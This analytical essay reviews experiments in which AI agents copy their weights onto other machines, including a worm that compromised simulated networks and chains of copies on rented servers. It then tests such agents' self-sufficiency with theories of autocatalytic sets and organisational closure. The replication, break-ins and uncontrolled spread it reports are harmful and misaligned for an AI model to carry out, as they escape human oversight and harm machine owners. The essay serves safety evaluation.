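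Guan and colleagues released their worm 15 separate times into an isolated network of 33 simulated machines, including servers, workstations and small household-type devices. Each run lasted seven days, which gave the worm time to try repeatedly. The worm used an openly available AI model that fitted on one graphics processor (GPU, the kind of chip that usually runs AI models) and had no special training for the task. On average, it gained full control of 23.1 machines and installed itself on 20.4 of them. The longest chains of copies reached seven generations, and the average across runs was 5.1.

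Seven generations of copies are much stronger evidence of fertility than a single working copy. Guan and colleagues found that individual attempts remained fragile, but the worm as a whole was resilient because its copies kept retrying difficult targets. Conditions were also unusually good, since the network had nothing in place to remove the copies.

### Chains that need no help

The copies in most of the Palisade researchers' chain tests were fertile but not independent, because the researchers restarted the agent at each step. In a further experiment, they rented four machines on three continents and gave one instruction to Qwen3.6-27B on the first. The agent copied its weights, its software and the instruction to the next machine, then started the copy there, which did the same. The chain made three copies in 2 hours and 41 minutes without human intervention. The researchers then stopped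 it while the last copy was still working.

In von Neumann's terms, the instruction was part of the description. Without it, a copied model would have waited for work instead of continuing the chain. Each copy had its own weights and did not rely on its parent once running. But the researchers had prepared a target for each copy and set up the copy's machine so that the same instruction would lead to that target. The last copy had no prepared target left. This chain is a single demonstration, so it gives no success rate. When Air and colleagues had agents start the next copy themselves in their main test environment, 2 of 32 runs succeeded with Qwen3.5-122B and 1 of 16 with Qwen3.6-35B.

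The adaptive worm depended on outside help in a different way. Copies on machines without a GPU could not run the model, so they sent their requests to copies that could. At first the network had no such copies, so machines outside it, representing an earlier stage of the worm's spread, ran the model. This work moved inside as the worm reached machines with GPUs. The average of 20.4 infected machines therefore includes both self-contained copies and virus-like ones that relied on other machines to run the model. An evaluator could test for independence by disconnecting the outside machines partway through and checking whether the worm kept spreading.

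Guan and colleagues call such threats "self-sustaining", meaning that the worm runs on computing power it has taken. This removes one dependence on its makers, but it does not show that the worm would last on a network whose owners were repairing machines.

### When the controlling model runs elsewhere

Claude Opus 4.6's 81% success rate is the highest in Palisade's results, but it is not a rate of self-replication. Claude and GPT models run on their developers' servers and had no access to their own weights, so they installed a different model, Qwen3.5-122B. The next generation would presumably have had Qwen's success rate rather than Claude's. Air and colleagues include these runs to estimate what open models may achieve once they catch up, and the runs are reasonable evidence for that.

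The Anthropic experiment has the same gap. GLM-5.2, a large open-weight model, spread a model across eight cloud machines that imitated Android devices. It reached all eight in four of five trials and seven in the other. According to 华尔街见闻's *Claude团队又搞事*, a Chinese account of the study, the model it installed was a different one with 8 billion parameters. GLM-5.2 ran on a separate server because the imitation devices were too small for it. The experiment therefore produced working copies of the small model but not of GLM-5.2, which controlled the process.

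The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026) reports responses to the experiments. Gregory Kurtzer, founder of the Rocky Linux operating system, wrote that they showed no self-replication, hacking or agency, and that the researchers had engineered the set-up to succeed. The AI researcher Ravid Shwartz-Ziv objected on similar grounds. Ethan Mollick, a Wharton professor, took the study as a reminder to watch for capability thresholds.

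Kurtzer is right that the trials did not show a model replicating itself, at least in von Neumann's sense. Zhou and Freeman had disclosed the separate server in their post, and their warning depends on a model small enough to run on cheap devices becoming as capable as GLM-5.2. Such a model could do the controlling from the devices themselves. Zhou and Freeman estimate that small models will reach that level by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their historical rate, and that small replicators may be possible soon afterwards.

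The estimate is based on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a measure of general ability. According to 虎嗅网's *AI安全的漏洞，可能就在你家* (2026), an article on a Chinese technology site, the researchers fitted a line to the scores of open models with up to 30 billion parameters and found a gain of about 13.7 points a year. The line fits the chosen models well ($R^2$ of 0.95), but it tracks general ability and doesn't establish when a model will manage this particular task. In Palisade's tests, success rose from 16% to 81% between two Claude versions released three months apart. A similar jump could occur while general ability improves steadily, so the estimated date could be too early or too late.

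Small models may already be closer to self-replicating on other hardware. Zhou and Freeman found that models of this size could do many of the individual steps but made mistakes when combining them. Yet Qwen3.6-27B, which is within their size limit, completed Palisade's whole process in a third of runs without a refusal. This may be because Palisade's targets were powerful servers, which can run a model with standard software, rather than imitation household devices.

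### Prepared targets and supplied tools

All the groups made access easier than usual. Each Palisade server had one simple weakness and no defensive software. Every machine in the worm's network had at least one planted weakness, a density Guan and colleagues call artificial. Zhou and Freeman left their devices open and describe the result as an upper bound on real-world success.

Air and colleagues reply that AI systems' ability to break into machines is improving separately, and that their main contribution concerns what happens after a break-in. Guan and colleagues similarly say they tested how well the agent adapts to realistic weaknesses, not whether it can find rare targets or avoid detection. These are fair answers if the question is whether an agent that already has access can make a working copy. They are less convincing for chains of copies, because every new copy has to find a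 usable machine. If only one machine in a thousand were suitable, and a copy succeeded on a third of those, it would succeed about once in 3,000 random tries. Air and colleagues acknowledge that finding suitable servers is probably the main obstacle outside the laboratory.

Critics can also object that researchers supplied the agents with tools. Guan and colleagues wrote extensive software for their worm, including a memory system and ready-made tools for common steps, because small models had trouble without it. Such software is part of the description if every descendant receives it, just as inherited enzymes are part of a bacterium, but it is outside help if it stays on the researchers' own server. A description can also gain useful information as it is passed on. In the Anthropic tests, according to 华尔街见闻, notes passed from one generation to the next raised the success rate for installing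 a model from 45% to as much as 84%.

Hardware affects both the number of available targets and the speed of copying. Palisade's agents needed servers with large GPUs, which are fast but make up a small share of the machines on the internet. Zhou and Freeman tested cheaper and more varied hardware. A 9-billion-parameter model got a model running on eight of the nine types they tried. *Anthropic says small AI models may soon copy themselves onto smart devices* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that they also ran a 26-billion-parameter model across 15 Android TV boxes, which cost about $55 each. Together, the boxes produced 0.39 tokens (words or parts of words) a second.

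According to 虎嗅网, the researchers estimated that at that speed the 26-billion-parameter model would need 71 to 150 hours to set up one new installation, and the 9-billion-parameter model 28 to 51 hours. If each installation made another in that time and none were lost, their number would double about every three to six days with the larger model and every one to two days with the smaller. Zhou and Freeman also estimate a doubling time of days. Copying was much faster in the Palisade tests, where each copy took 30 to 60 minutes.

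A replicator would have plenty of cheap devices to run on. Kimwolf, a network of hijacked machines, infected more than two million devices, mostly TV boxes. A replicator on that scale would still have only about as much computing power as 40 of Nvidia's H100 data-centre chips. Anthropic said it had not yet seen a replicator running entirely out of control, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic警告：小型AI模型数月内或实现自我复制，能推理、难关停* (2026), a Chinese news report. Anthropic's researchers set up the model on TV boxes by hand, so their experiment showed that a copy could run there, but not that it could make another.

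## Autocatalytic closure: a set of processes that makes its own catalysts

An agent that rents its own server has to earn the rent, but it can earn money only while running on a server. Origin-of-life researchers face a similar circle in chemistry, because cells depend on molecules that cells make. They describe such circles as autocatalytic sets, which have an exact definition and can be found with a fast algorithm. Neither the definition nor the algorithm requires the sets to consist of molecules, so an analyst can apply both to money, servers and software.

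### Catalysts and inputs

A catalyst speeds up a process without being used up. *The Expected Number of Viable Autocatalytic Sets in Chemical Reaction Systems* (Kauffman and Steel, 2020) gives the example of making a wooden table. The wood and nails are inputs because making the table uses them up. The hammer is a catalyst because it makes the work much quicker and the carpenter still has it afterwards. In the same way, a factory is a catalyst for the goods it produces.

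In 1971 the theoretical biologist Stuart Kauffman proposed that a group of molecules could reproduce collectively if its members catalysed one another's formation. *Molecular Diversity Required for the Formation of Autocatalytic Sets* points out that no molecule in such a group needs to copy itself. A test for self-copying alone could therefore miss a group that sustains itself.

Kauffman called this property catalytic closure. Gabora and Steel (2017), in *Autocatalytic networks in cognition and the origin of culture*, explain that "closure" means that catalysis connects the members densely enough, not that the group is sealed off. The group can still grow by taking in new items. Closure of constraints, a criterion that biologists apply to organisms, is a separate idea.

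### The definition of a RAF set

The standard definition dates from a 2004 paper by Wim Hordijk and the mathematician Mike Steel. Hordijk (2023), in *A Concise and Formal Definition of RAF Sets and the RAF Algorithm*, starts with four things that the analyst has to list:

- $X$, the types of item involved
- $R$, the reactions, each of which turns some inputs $A$ into some outputs $B$
- $C$, the catalysis relation, which contains the pair $(x, r)$ if item $x$ can catalyse reaction $r$
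- $F$, the food set, which contains the items that the environment supplies freely

The closure of the food set, written $\mathrm{cl}_{R'}(F)$, contains the food and everything that a given set of reactions $R'$ can build from it. To find it, we start with the food and add the outputs of every reaction in $R'$ whose inputs are all available, repeating this until nothing new appears.

$R'$ is a RAF set if it contains at least one reaction and every reaction $r$ in it, with inputs $A$, satisfies

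$$A \subseteq \mathrm{cl}_{R'}(F) \quad \text{and} \quad (x, r) \in C \ \text{ for some } x \in \mathrm{cl}_{R'}(F).$$

RAF stands for "reflexively autocatalytic and food-generated". The set is reflexively autocatalytic because, for each reaction, it can build at least one catalyst or the food already contains one. It is food-generated because it can build all its inputs from the food.

For the closure, a reaction counts as possible once its inputs are available, even if its catalyst does not exist yet. This makes sense in chemistry because most catalysed reactions also happen without the catalyst, only more slowly. If two molecules catalyse each other's formation, one of them can form by chance and start the loop.

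A constructively autocatalytic set (CAF) is a RAF set whose reactions can happen in an order that gives each one its inputs and a catalyst when its turn comes, so the set does not depend on such luck. Many RAF sets do not meet this stricter condition.

### The algorithm

The algorithm works by elimination:

1. Start with all the reactions.
2. Compute the closure of the food set for the reactions that remain.
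3. Delete every reaction that has an input missing from the closure, or no catalyst in it.
4. If step 3 deleted anything, return to step 2. Otherwise stop.

The reactions that remain form the largest RAF set in the network, which contains every other RAF set. If none remain, the network has no RAF set. The algorithm never deletes a reaction it should have kept, because deletions can only shrink the closure, so a reaction that lacks an input or a catalyst at one stage cannot regain it later.

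Hordijk gives a worst-case running time proportional to $|X||R|^3$, where $|X|$ is the number of items and $|R|$ the number of reactions. Sousa, Hordijk and colleagues give a tighter bound, proportional to $|R|^2 \log |R|$, in *Autocatalytic sets in E. coli metabolism* (2015). They also report that the average time grew more slowly than $|R|^2$ in tests on random networks, some with several million reactions. A list of everything an agent depends on would be tiny by comparison, so writing the list would be harder than running the algorithm on it.

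### The rented-server agent as a reaction network

Consider the rented-server agent again, now using its earnings to rent servers for new copies of itself. Its food set has four items: task offers $t$, rentable servers $e$, a stored file of weights $w$, and a verified account $k$ with a hosting company. Three reactions connect them, with the catalyst above each arrow:

$$r_1:\ t \xrightarrow{\,a\,} m \qquad\quad r_2:\ m + e \xrightarrow{\,k\,} s \qquad\quad r_3:\ w + s \xrightarrow{\,a\,} a$$

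In $r_1$ the running agent $a$ turns task offers into money $m$. In $r_2$ the money buys server time $s$ through the account. In $r_3$ the running agent installs the weights on the new server and starts another running agent.

$r_1$ produces money from the food set, $r_2$ then produces server time, and $r_3$ then produces a running agent. The closure therefore contains all seven items. It includes the inputs and a catalyst for each reaction, so the three reactions form a RAF set.

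Now remove the account from the food set and run the algorithm again.

| Pass | Reactions at the start | Closure of the food set | Deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $r_1, r_2, r_3$ | $t, e, w, m, s, a$ | $r_2$, which has no account to catalyse it |
| 2 | $r_1, r_3$ | $t, e, w, m$ | $r_3$, which has no server time, and $r_1$, which has no running agent |
| 3 | None | $t, e, w$ | Nothing |

Without $r_2$ there is no server time, so $r_3$ cannot produce a running agent, and $r_1$ then has no agent to do its work. The algorithm finds the failures of $r_3$ and $r_1$ in the same pass because it checks all the remaining reactions against one closure. It ends with no RAF set.

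The agent has the same abilities in both cases. The verdict changed because the analyst stopped treating a verified account as something the environment supplies. In practice, a person or company has to provide that account, just as customers offer the tasks, hosting companies offer the servers, and somebody trained the model and stored the weights. Removing any one of these other food items also leaves no RAF set.

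An analyst could instead ask whether the agent can get an account by itself. This adds a fourth reaction, in which the running agent turns a hosting company's sign-up form into a verified account. If the food set contains the form instead of the account, all four reactions form a RAF set. The identity-check task in RepliBench effectively tests whether this fourth reaction works. All the models AISI tested failed it, so they could have an account only if it was supplied from outside, as part of the food set.

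Somebody outside the network also has to start the first agent. Under the stricter CAF rule, no reaction can begin even with the account in place, because $r_1$ needs a running agent, $r_2$ needs money and $r_3$ needs server time. A chance reaction can start a chemical loop, but a file of weights will not be installed on a server by chance.

Sousa and colleagues found a similar problem in *E. coli*. Its metabolism produces the energy-carrying molecule ATP, but they had to include ATP in the initial food set because the reactions could not start without it.

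Whether something is listed as an input or a catalyst can also change the result. The working agent uses up server time, so a more literal version of $r_1$ would list $s$ as an input. But then money and server time would each require the other, so the closure would contain neither and the algorithm would delete everything. Xavier, Hordijk and colleagues (2020), in *Autocatalytic chemical networks at the origin of metabolism*, mention the name "pseudo-RAF" for networks like this that can persist once they exist but cannot arise from their food. Persistence matters more to an evaluator worried about an agent that is already running. Adding an opening balance to the food set would restore the RAF set, but would also treat a single payment as a permanent supply.

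### Food sets in real metabolism

Studies of real cells show how much depends on the food set. Xavier and colleagues assembled 5,994 reactions from the metabolism of microbes that live without oxygen, then looked for the largest RAF set under different assumptions about what the early Earth supplied.

| Food set | Reactions in the largest RAF set |
|---|---|
| Inorganic compounds and metals | 8 |
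| The same, plus four simple organic compounds such as acetate | 16 |
| The same, plus all organic cofactors | 1,335 |

Cofactors are small molecules that help enzymes work. Today's cells make many of them, so treating them all as food assumes that some other process was already producing them. The result depends on which molecules are treated as food, which makes it hard to give a single answer to whether the network sustains itself. Xavier and colleagues use this dependence to study which molecules might have allowed early metabolism to expand.

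In *E. coli*, Sousa and colleagues found a RAF set containing 1,787 of 1,826 reactions, or 98%. But the 438-item food set included generic catalysts that the researchers added to fill gaps in the data. One of these, "Protein", was assigned to reactions whose enzymes had no known cofactor, and removing it alone cuts the RAF set by more than 1,600 reactions. A living cell has to make its proteins, so the 98% figure leaves out much of what the cell does to maintain itself. An analysis of an AI agent would have the same weakness if it included "technical support" in the food set.

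The researchers also used the algorithm to find out which food items mattered. They removed the items one at a time and found 117 whose loss shrank the RAF set. Any one of the other 321 could be removed without shrinking it, but removing all of them at once did shrink it, because some were substitutes for one another. The smallest food set they found had 123 items. They proved that finding the smallest one is NP-complete, so no known method is fast for every large network.

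An evaluator could do the same for an agent. Suppose another company rents servers for cryptocurrency without asking for a verified account, so that the running agent can catalyse the purchase by itself. Removing $k$ then deletes only $r_2$, and the rest still forms a RAF set. The agent can now lose either company's servers, but not both. Ten food items have 1,024 combinations, so a computer could check them all and list every combination of supplies that the agent cannot lose. The list would help show which people or companies could withdraw something the agent needs, which current evaluations do not record.

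A catalyst's importance may also be hard to guess from the number of reactions it catalyses. In the *E. coli* network, a molecule called PRPP catalyses one reaction, but removing that reaction shrinks the RAF set by 1,377 reactions. The network can make the reaction's product in seven other ways, but PRPP is also an input to its only route to NADH, which many other reactions need.

### How easily RAF sets arise in random networks

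Kauffman thought autocatalytic sets would arise almost inevitably once a chemical mixture became complex enough. Researchers usually test this claim with the binary polymer model, in which molecules are strings of 0s and 1s up to a maximum length $n$. Reactions join two strings or cut one in two, and each string has a fixed chance $p$ of catalysing each reaction. The food set consists of the shortest strings.

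A string of length $n$ can form in $n - 1$ ways, one for each place where two shorter strings could join. As the maximum length rises, the number of reactions therefore grows faster than the number of molecules. For a fixed $p$, each molecule catalyses more and more reactions, and a RAF set eventually becomes almost certain.

RAF sets become likely with a modest amount of catalysis. *The Structure of Autocatalytic Sets* (Hordijk, Steel and Kauffman, 2012) reports that this happens when each molecule catalyses between one and two reactions on average, at least for strings of up to 20 units. Elchanan Mossel and Steel proved in 2005 that this average only needs to rise in proportion to the maximum string length, $n$, for RAF sets to remain likely as strings get longer.

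These results assume that catalysis is spread fairly evenly. Kim and Sönmez (2026), in *Can a self-sustaining chemical network emerge due to just a few catalysts?*, give each molecule a random level of activity, so that a few can be far more active than the rest. They prove that if the distribution is so uneven that its mean is infinite, RAF sets can become almost certain as $n$ grows, even while the general level of catalysis falls towards zero. A single highly active molecule can be enough for an RAF set to form.

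Kauffman and Steel consider the extreme case where a molecule catalyses either every reaction or none. In their simple networks, each reaction uses only food as input and makes a distinct product. If one reaction produces a universal catalyst, any group of reactions that includes that reaction is a RAF set. With ten reactions, at least 512 of the 1,023 possible groups are then RAF sets.

This matters for agents because a general-purpose agent can help with many kinds of process. It catalyses two of the three reactions in the rented-server network, and it could probably catalyse many more if the analyst listed them. It would therefore pass the test easily, and passing would show little beyond its versatility.

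### Economies and cultures

Several researchers have applied the same definition outside chemistry. Hordijk and Kauffman (2022), in *Emergence of Autocatalytic Sets in a Simple Model of Technological Evolution*, treat an economy as a network in which raw materials are the food and goods such as hammers and computers catalyse the production of other goods. Their model builds new goods by combining existing ones. In the simulations, no good had more than four components. An economy with $n$ types of good could therefore expect its next step to add

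$$\sum_{i=1}^{4} 0.01^i \binom{n}{i}$$

new ones, where $\binom{n}{i}$ is the number of ways to choose $i$ existing goods and $0.01^i$ is the chance that a given combination yields something useful. Starting from 10 goods, the economy gains about one new good every ten steps. By the time it has 400 goods, it gains about 33 in a single step. This gives the long flat period and sudden rise that economic historians see in real growth.

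Hordijk and Kauffman then gave each good a fixed chance $p_c$ of catalysing the production of each other good. They ran the model 1,000 times at each of 16 values of $p_c$, stopping each run at 1,000 goods, and applied the RAF algorithm to the result. At a $p_c$ of 0.0044, about half the runs contained a RAF set. At that value, each good catalysed 5.5 production processes on average, several times what the polymer model requires, probably because each good in this model can be made in only one way.

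When a RAF set appeared, it was usually large. In about 330 of the 1,000 runs at that level, it included all or nearly all of the economy. In a separate run with more catalysis, the RAF set that appeared at step 190 already covered 337 of 405 production processes. Removing a single process from the final set usually made little difference, but in a few cases it destroyed most of the set.

Hordijk and Kauffman's model shows that combining goods at random can produce autocatalytic sets. They conclude that their results strongly support the view of the economy as an autocatalytic set, but the model assigns catalysts at random and uses no data on real industries, so it cannot show that any actual economy has this structure. It also leaves out workers, who would appear in almost every reaction of a realistic version.

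The model has no prices either. *Autocatalytic Sets Extended* (Hordijk and Steel, 2012) had already shown that a generalised algorithm could include them. In its toy economy, each person has a maximum price they can pay for each good they need and a minimum price at which they will produce each good they make. A group is viable if every member can afford to buy each good they need from someone in the group. The algorithm finds the largest viable group by repeatedly removing people who cannot buy everything they need from those who remain. However, sellers in this economy can produce unlimited amounts, so buyers never compete. An agent looking for work or scarce server time would have to compete for it.

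Gabora and Steel extend the idea to culture. In their model, memories and ideas replace molecules, and a reaction occurs when one idea calls up or changes another. They suggest that early human ancestors needed an outside stimulus to catalyse each recollection. As brains grew and memories became more detailed, one memory could increasingly trigger another, which allowed streams of thought and eventually cumulative culture. They link this change to *Homo erectus*, about two million years ago. The proposal is hard to test because researchers cannot list the ideas in a mind as they can the molecules in a chemical system.

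The choice of food set is unsettled here as well. Gabora and Steel's basic comparison with chemistry uses innate concepts as the food, while an example in *How Does Culture Evolve?* (2024) includes something a person has learned individually in the food set. The second choice makes it easier for the mind to qualify because it has more to start with.

### Rates, costs and boundaries

*Required Levels of Catalysis for Emergence of Autocatalytic Sets* describes autocatalytic sets as necessary but not sufficient for life, so passing the test does not show that even a chemical system is alive. The main limitation for an evaluator is that the definition covers which processes depend on which, but not how fast they run.

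Hordijk and Steel simulated four reactions that competed for the same food. The products of two reactions catalysed each other's formation, and the other two reactions had no catalysts. When nothing broke down, the catalysed products grew exponentially and the others only linearly. When products could break down, the catalysed products levelled off but remained more abundant. When breakdown was fast enough relative to formation, this advantage disappeared. The catalysed pair was a RAF set in every simulation, and an agent's network would likewise remain a RAF set whether its copies lasted for a year or an hour.

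The definition also treats strong and weak catalysts alike. Sousa and colleagues mention a reaction that a cofactor speeds up ten-billion-fold by itself, and a hundred million times more than that when combined with its enzyme. The cofactor would count as a catalyst with or without the enzyme, and an agent that completes one paid task a month would count as a catalyst for earning money.

A recent theorem might seem to fill part of this gap. *Bridging two theoretical frameworks of autocatalysis* (Golnik, Gatter and colleagues, 2026) proves that every RAF set that is not a CAF contains a loop that can produce a net surplus of all its own items. The rented-server network is such a set. If $r_1$ runs three times, $r_2$ twice and $r_3$ once, the network gains one unit each of money, server time and running agent.

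But the result would be the same if server time cost a hundred units of money. Running $r_1$ 201 times would still leave a surplus of everything, because the agent in this model can work without limit and pays no rent while it works. Whether a real agent can do enough work before the rent is due depends on its break-even ratio, which the network does not include.

Some versions of the theory include inhibitors, which block a reaction whenever they are present. A fraud alert could be an inhibitor. If paid work triggers an alert that blocks server purchases, the network no longer contains an uninhibited RAF set. Hordijk and Steel show that running the algorithm $2^k$ times can find uninhibited RAF sets when there are $k$ groups of inhibitors, which is practical if $k$ is small. But this framework treats inhibition as all or nothing, so a hosting company that catches one fraudulent account in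 ten would have to count as catching either all of them or none.

The definition does not set a natural boundary for the system either. Combining two RAF sets always gives another, and the algorithm returns the largest. Hordijk and colleagues give an example of five reactions that can be split into two RAF sets with no reactions in common, although the algorithm returns them as one. Kauffman and Steel cite a laboratory network of seven RNA reactions in which more than half of the 128 possible subsets are RAF sets. If an analyst of the rented-server agent added the hosting company's staff, their wages and the company's other customers, the algorithm might well return a set that included them all, and nothing in the mathematics would identify the agent as the part that matters.

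A large food set makes the test even easier to pass. In the *E. coli* network, 63 reactions have all their inputs and a catalyst in the food set, so each is a RAF set by itself. A word processor would qualify in the same way if the food set included the program, the computer and someone's typing. *Minimality in Reflexive and Stoichiometric Autocatalysis* (Golnik, Gatter and colleagues, 2026) proves that any set of reactions whose inputs can be built from the food set becomes a RAF set under infinitely many choices of catalyst. An analyst who can choose what counts as a catalyst can therefore make almost any working software pass.

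One remedy is to stop food items from acting as catalysts, as Hordijk and Kauffman did in one of their runs. The word processor would then fail the test. The rented-server agent would also fail, because the account that catalyses $r_2$ comes from outside. An agent that could open its own accounts would pass, but it would still rely on people for tasks, servers and weights, because this rule restricts only catalysts.

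## Organisational closure in living things, and the dispute over software

An autocatalytic set may take its catalysts from the food set, so the rented-server agent could pass that test with an account that somebody else had to supply. Biologists who study whole organisms usually require more, namely organisational closure, in which the parts that direct a system's processes depend on one another to exist. A cell, for example, makes the enzymes that run its chemistry, the ribosomes that build those enzymes and the membrane that holds everything together.

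In *Genealogies of organizational closure*, Rubin, Roli and colleagues (2026) list eight versions of the idea and complain that people often confuse it with simple feedback. The most useful versions for judging software are autopoiesis, Robert Rosen's metabolism-repair systems and closure of constraints. All three let matter and energy come from outside, but some specify more precisely than others what a system has to make for itself.

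### Autopoiesis

The Chilean biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela introduced the term autopoiesis, from the Greek for "self-making", in the early 1970s. In 1974, with Ricardo Uribe, they defined an autopoietic system as a network of processes that produce components (quoted in Bianchini, 2023, *Autopoiesis of the artificial*). Those components must take part in the network that produced them and make it a distinct unit in the space where they exist. In a cell, chemical reactions produce the molecules of the membrane, and the membrane keeps the reacting molecules close enough together for the reactions to continue.

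Autopoiesis does not require reproduction. Maturana and Varela held that an organism has to exist as a unit before it can reproduce, so a sterile mule is as autopoietic as a horse. An AI agent might also copy itself without being autopoietic.

The definition does not specify a material either. Bianchini finds that most AI systems lack the main features of autopoiesis, but sees no reason in principle why an artificial system could not have them. The early computer models were less self-sufficient than the theory requires. According to Rubin and colleagues, the first, from 1974, received essential catalysts from outside, much as the rented-server agent received its account.

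It is hard to say whether that agent is autopoietic, because nothing about it clearly corresponds to a membrane. Passwords keep other customers out of its files, but the hosting company's staff could still delete those files. It is also unclear whether a boundary should enclose one server or every server that holds a copy of it. Montévil and Mossio (2015), in *Biological organisation as closure of constraints*, criticise the theory of autopoiesis for this kind of vagueness. They say it does not specify which parts must maintain one another, or at what level of description, so it does not clearly separate organisms from other circular chains of events.

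### Rosen's metabolism-repair systems

The theoretical biologist Robert Rosen started from a problem of infinite regress. A catalyst $f$ turns raw material $A$ into a product $B$. Catalysts wear out, so the system needs a repair process $\Phi$ that makes new $f$ from $B$. But whatever carries out the repair also wears out, so the system needs a further process $\beta$ to renew $\Phi$:

$$A \xrightarrow{\,f\,} B \qquad\quad B \xrightarrow{\,\Phi\,} f \qquad\quad f \xrightarrow{\,\beta\,} \Phi$$

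Adding a fourth process to renew $\beta$ would only postpone the problem. In a solution first published in 1958, Rosen proposed that in a suitably organised system the products of metabolism already determine $\beta$. The chain then forms a loop, and nothing outside the system has to renew the catalysts. Rosen called this a metabolism-repair system, or (M,R)-system.

Rosen described the result in Aristotle's terms. The material cause of a thing is what it comes from, and the efficient cause is what makes it. In the first step above, $A$ is the material cause of $B$ and $f$ is the efficient cause. Rosen held that organisms, and only organisms, are "closed to efficient causation", which means that they produce all their own efficient causes, though they can take in materials such as food from outside. The rented-server agent clearly fails this test, because its chips are among the efficient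 causes of everything it does and a factory makes them.

Rosen also held that no computer program could fully reproduce this kind of organisation. In 2009 Mossio and colleagues published a computable model of it, which appeared to refute the claim. Rubin and colleagues reply that the model counts a calculation as computable even if it never finishes. They argue that if every calculation has to finish, the model faces the halting problem, which is that no procedure can determine for every program whether it will eventually stop. They describe their conclusions as provisional.

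This reply has little bearing on software agents. Operating systems are meant to run without finishing, and it can still be possible to work out what a particular program will do without a general procedure for all programs. A program may also be able to rent a server even if no program can reproduce everything about a cell.

### Closure of constraints

Montévil and Mossio consider Rosen's account too abstract to apply, because it gives little help in finding the efficient causes in a real system. They replace efficient causes with constraints, which an observer can identify by watching what changes and what stays the same.

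Take a process in which $A$ becomes $B$ over some timescale $\tau$. Something, $C$, is a constraint on that process if it meets two conditions:

1. The process turns out differently under the influence of $C$ than it does without it.
2. The features of $C$ that make this difference are the same after the process as before it.

In symbols,

$$A \xrightarrow{\,C\,} B \quad (\tau).$$

Blood vessels are a constraint on the transport of oxygen. Without them, oxygen would only diffuse slowly through the body, and their shape does not change in the time blood takes to circulate. Over months, however, their shape changes as the body grows new vessels. An enzyme is likewise a constraint on the reaction it speeds up. It binds briefly to other molecules, returns to its original form by the end of the reaction, and breaks down much later. Whether something is a constraint therefore depends on the process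 and the timescale.

One constraint depends on another when the second helps to produce or repair it:

$$A_1 \xrightarrow{\,C_1\,} B_1 \quad (\tau_1) \qquad\qquad A_2 \xrightarrow{\,C_2\,} C_1 \quad (\tau_2)$$

Here $C_1$ depends on $C_2$, and $C_2$ is "generative" for $C_1$. The dependence is direct if $C_2$ acts on the last step in producing some feature that $C_1$ needs for its role, and indirect if other necessary steps follow.

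A set of constraints realises closure if each constraint depends directly on at least one other in the set, and at least one other depends on it, directly or indirectly. Montévil and Mossio add that the set must not divide into two smaller closed sets, because those would be two systems.

A simplified piece of a bacterium shows how this works. Ribosomes join amino acids into proteins, including an enzyme called RNA polymerase. That enzyme joins smaller molecules called nucleotides into RNA, including the RNA that makes up much of each ribosome:

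$$\text{amino acids} \xrightarrow{\text{ribosome}} \text{polymerase} \qquad\quad \text{nucleotides} \xrightarrow{\text{polymerase}} \text{ribosomal RNA}$$

Ribosomes and polymerase each help to make the other, if we ignore the folding and assembly in between. Amino acids and nucleotides are inputs, because the cell uses them up. Montévil and Mossio reserve the term "closure" for the largest set of mutually dependent constraints in the available description, so they would not apply it to ribosomes and polymerase alone. The heart and lungs also depend on each other, but only the whole set of organs realises closure.

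An organisationally closed system can still depend on external constraints. In an abstract example with five constraints, $C_1$ to $C_4$ depend on other constraints and $C_2$ to $C_5$ are generative. Only $C_2$, $C_3$ and $C_4$ are both dependent and generative, so they form the closed set. The system needs $C_5$ but does not maintain it.

A closed set also has to connect fast processes with slow ones. Suppose $C_3$ renews $C_2$, $C_4$ renews $C_3$ and $C_2$ renews $C_4$. The differences between the timescale on which each constraint acts and the timescale of its renewal must add up to zero around the loop:

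$$(\tau_2 - \tau_3) + (\tau_3 - \tau_4) + (\tau_4 - \tau_2) = 0$$

Unless all the timescales are equal, at least one difference is positive and at least one is negative, so somewhere in the loop a fast process has to maintain something that acts slowly. In bone, for example, cells quickly produce an enzyme, alkaline phosphatase, that shapes the much slower mineralisation.

### The constraints on a rented-server agent

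The table applies this account to the rented-server agent. The lifetimes are rough assumptions for the sake of the example.

| Constraint | Process it shapes | How long it lasts | Who renews it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Turning text into the agent's next decision | Until the disk fails or someone deletes the file | The agent, by copying the file |
| Control software | Turning decisions into commands | Weeks or months, until something it relies on changes | The agent |
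| Operating system | Sharing the hardware among programs | Months, until it needs security repairs | The agent or the hosting company |
| Chips | Carrying out the calculations | Years | Chip makers and the hosting company's technicians |
| Power equipment | Delivering electricity to the chips | Years or decades | The hosting company and the electricity supplier |
| Hosting account | Turning payments into access to a server | Until the company closes it | The hosting company and whoever verified their identity |

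The table omits money and electricity because the agent uses them up, which makes them inputs rather than constraints. Montévil and Mossio draw the same distinction for the heart. Its structure is a constraint that channels chemical energy into moving blood, while the energy is part of the process.

The six constraints together do not realise closure. The agent needs its chips, but none of the other five constraints makes or repairs a chip, so the chips do not meet the requirement that each constraint depend on another in the set. The power equipment and the account fail for the same reason. All three are in the same position as $C_5$.

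The first three constraints might pass by themselves. Suppose the agent runs on several servers, and every few days one of them loses its files and a copy of the agent on another server restores them. The control software copies the weights, the operating system writes the control software to disk, and the control software installs the operating system. The weights contribute because the model needs them to decide what to install. Each of the three depends directly on another and helps to renew another. They cannot be divided into two closed sets, since each set would need at least two members. The software therefore realises closure, with the hardware as an external constraint.

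Rubin and colleagues reach a more negative conclusion about AI agents. They accept that memory, tool use and learning within a conversation give agents some circular organisation, but they say these feedback loops do not regenerate the constraints that make them possible. They are right about the hardware and the training that produced the weights, but their claim is too broad for the software, because the agents in Palisade's chain experiment installed their own weights and software on new machines.

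The result also depends on how often things break. If the agent ran on a single reliable disk, its files might last for years without needing renewal. Under the definition, the files would then not depend on each other and the agent would not have closure, even though it was working well. Closure describes how a system replaces what it loses, so a system that loses very little may not qualify.

### Days and years

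Over a few days, the chips are a fixed background, and a software system that repairs itself could continue without anyone making a new one. Over twenty years, if each server lasts five years, the same lineage of copies would use four sets of hardware, all of which people would have to make.

Montévil and Mossio say that a description of closure must cover a period long enough to include all the relevant timescales. For an adult mammal, these range from a fraction of a second to a substantial part of its life. By that standard, a week is too short to judge an agent whose chips last for years. But an evaluator may care more about the week, because an agent that could run unaided until its hardware wore out would have years to cause harm.

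The agent needs electricity, so it depends on people's work even in the short term. Power equipment may last for decades, but grid operators have to balance supply and demand continuously. An analyst could count their work as part of the environment, but the agent would still stop without it.

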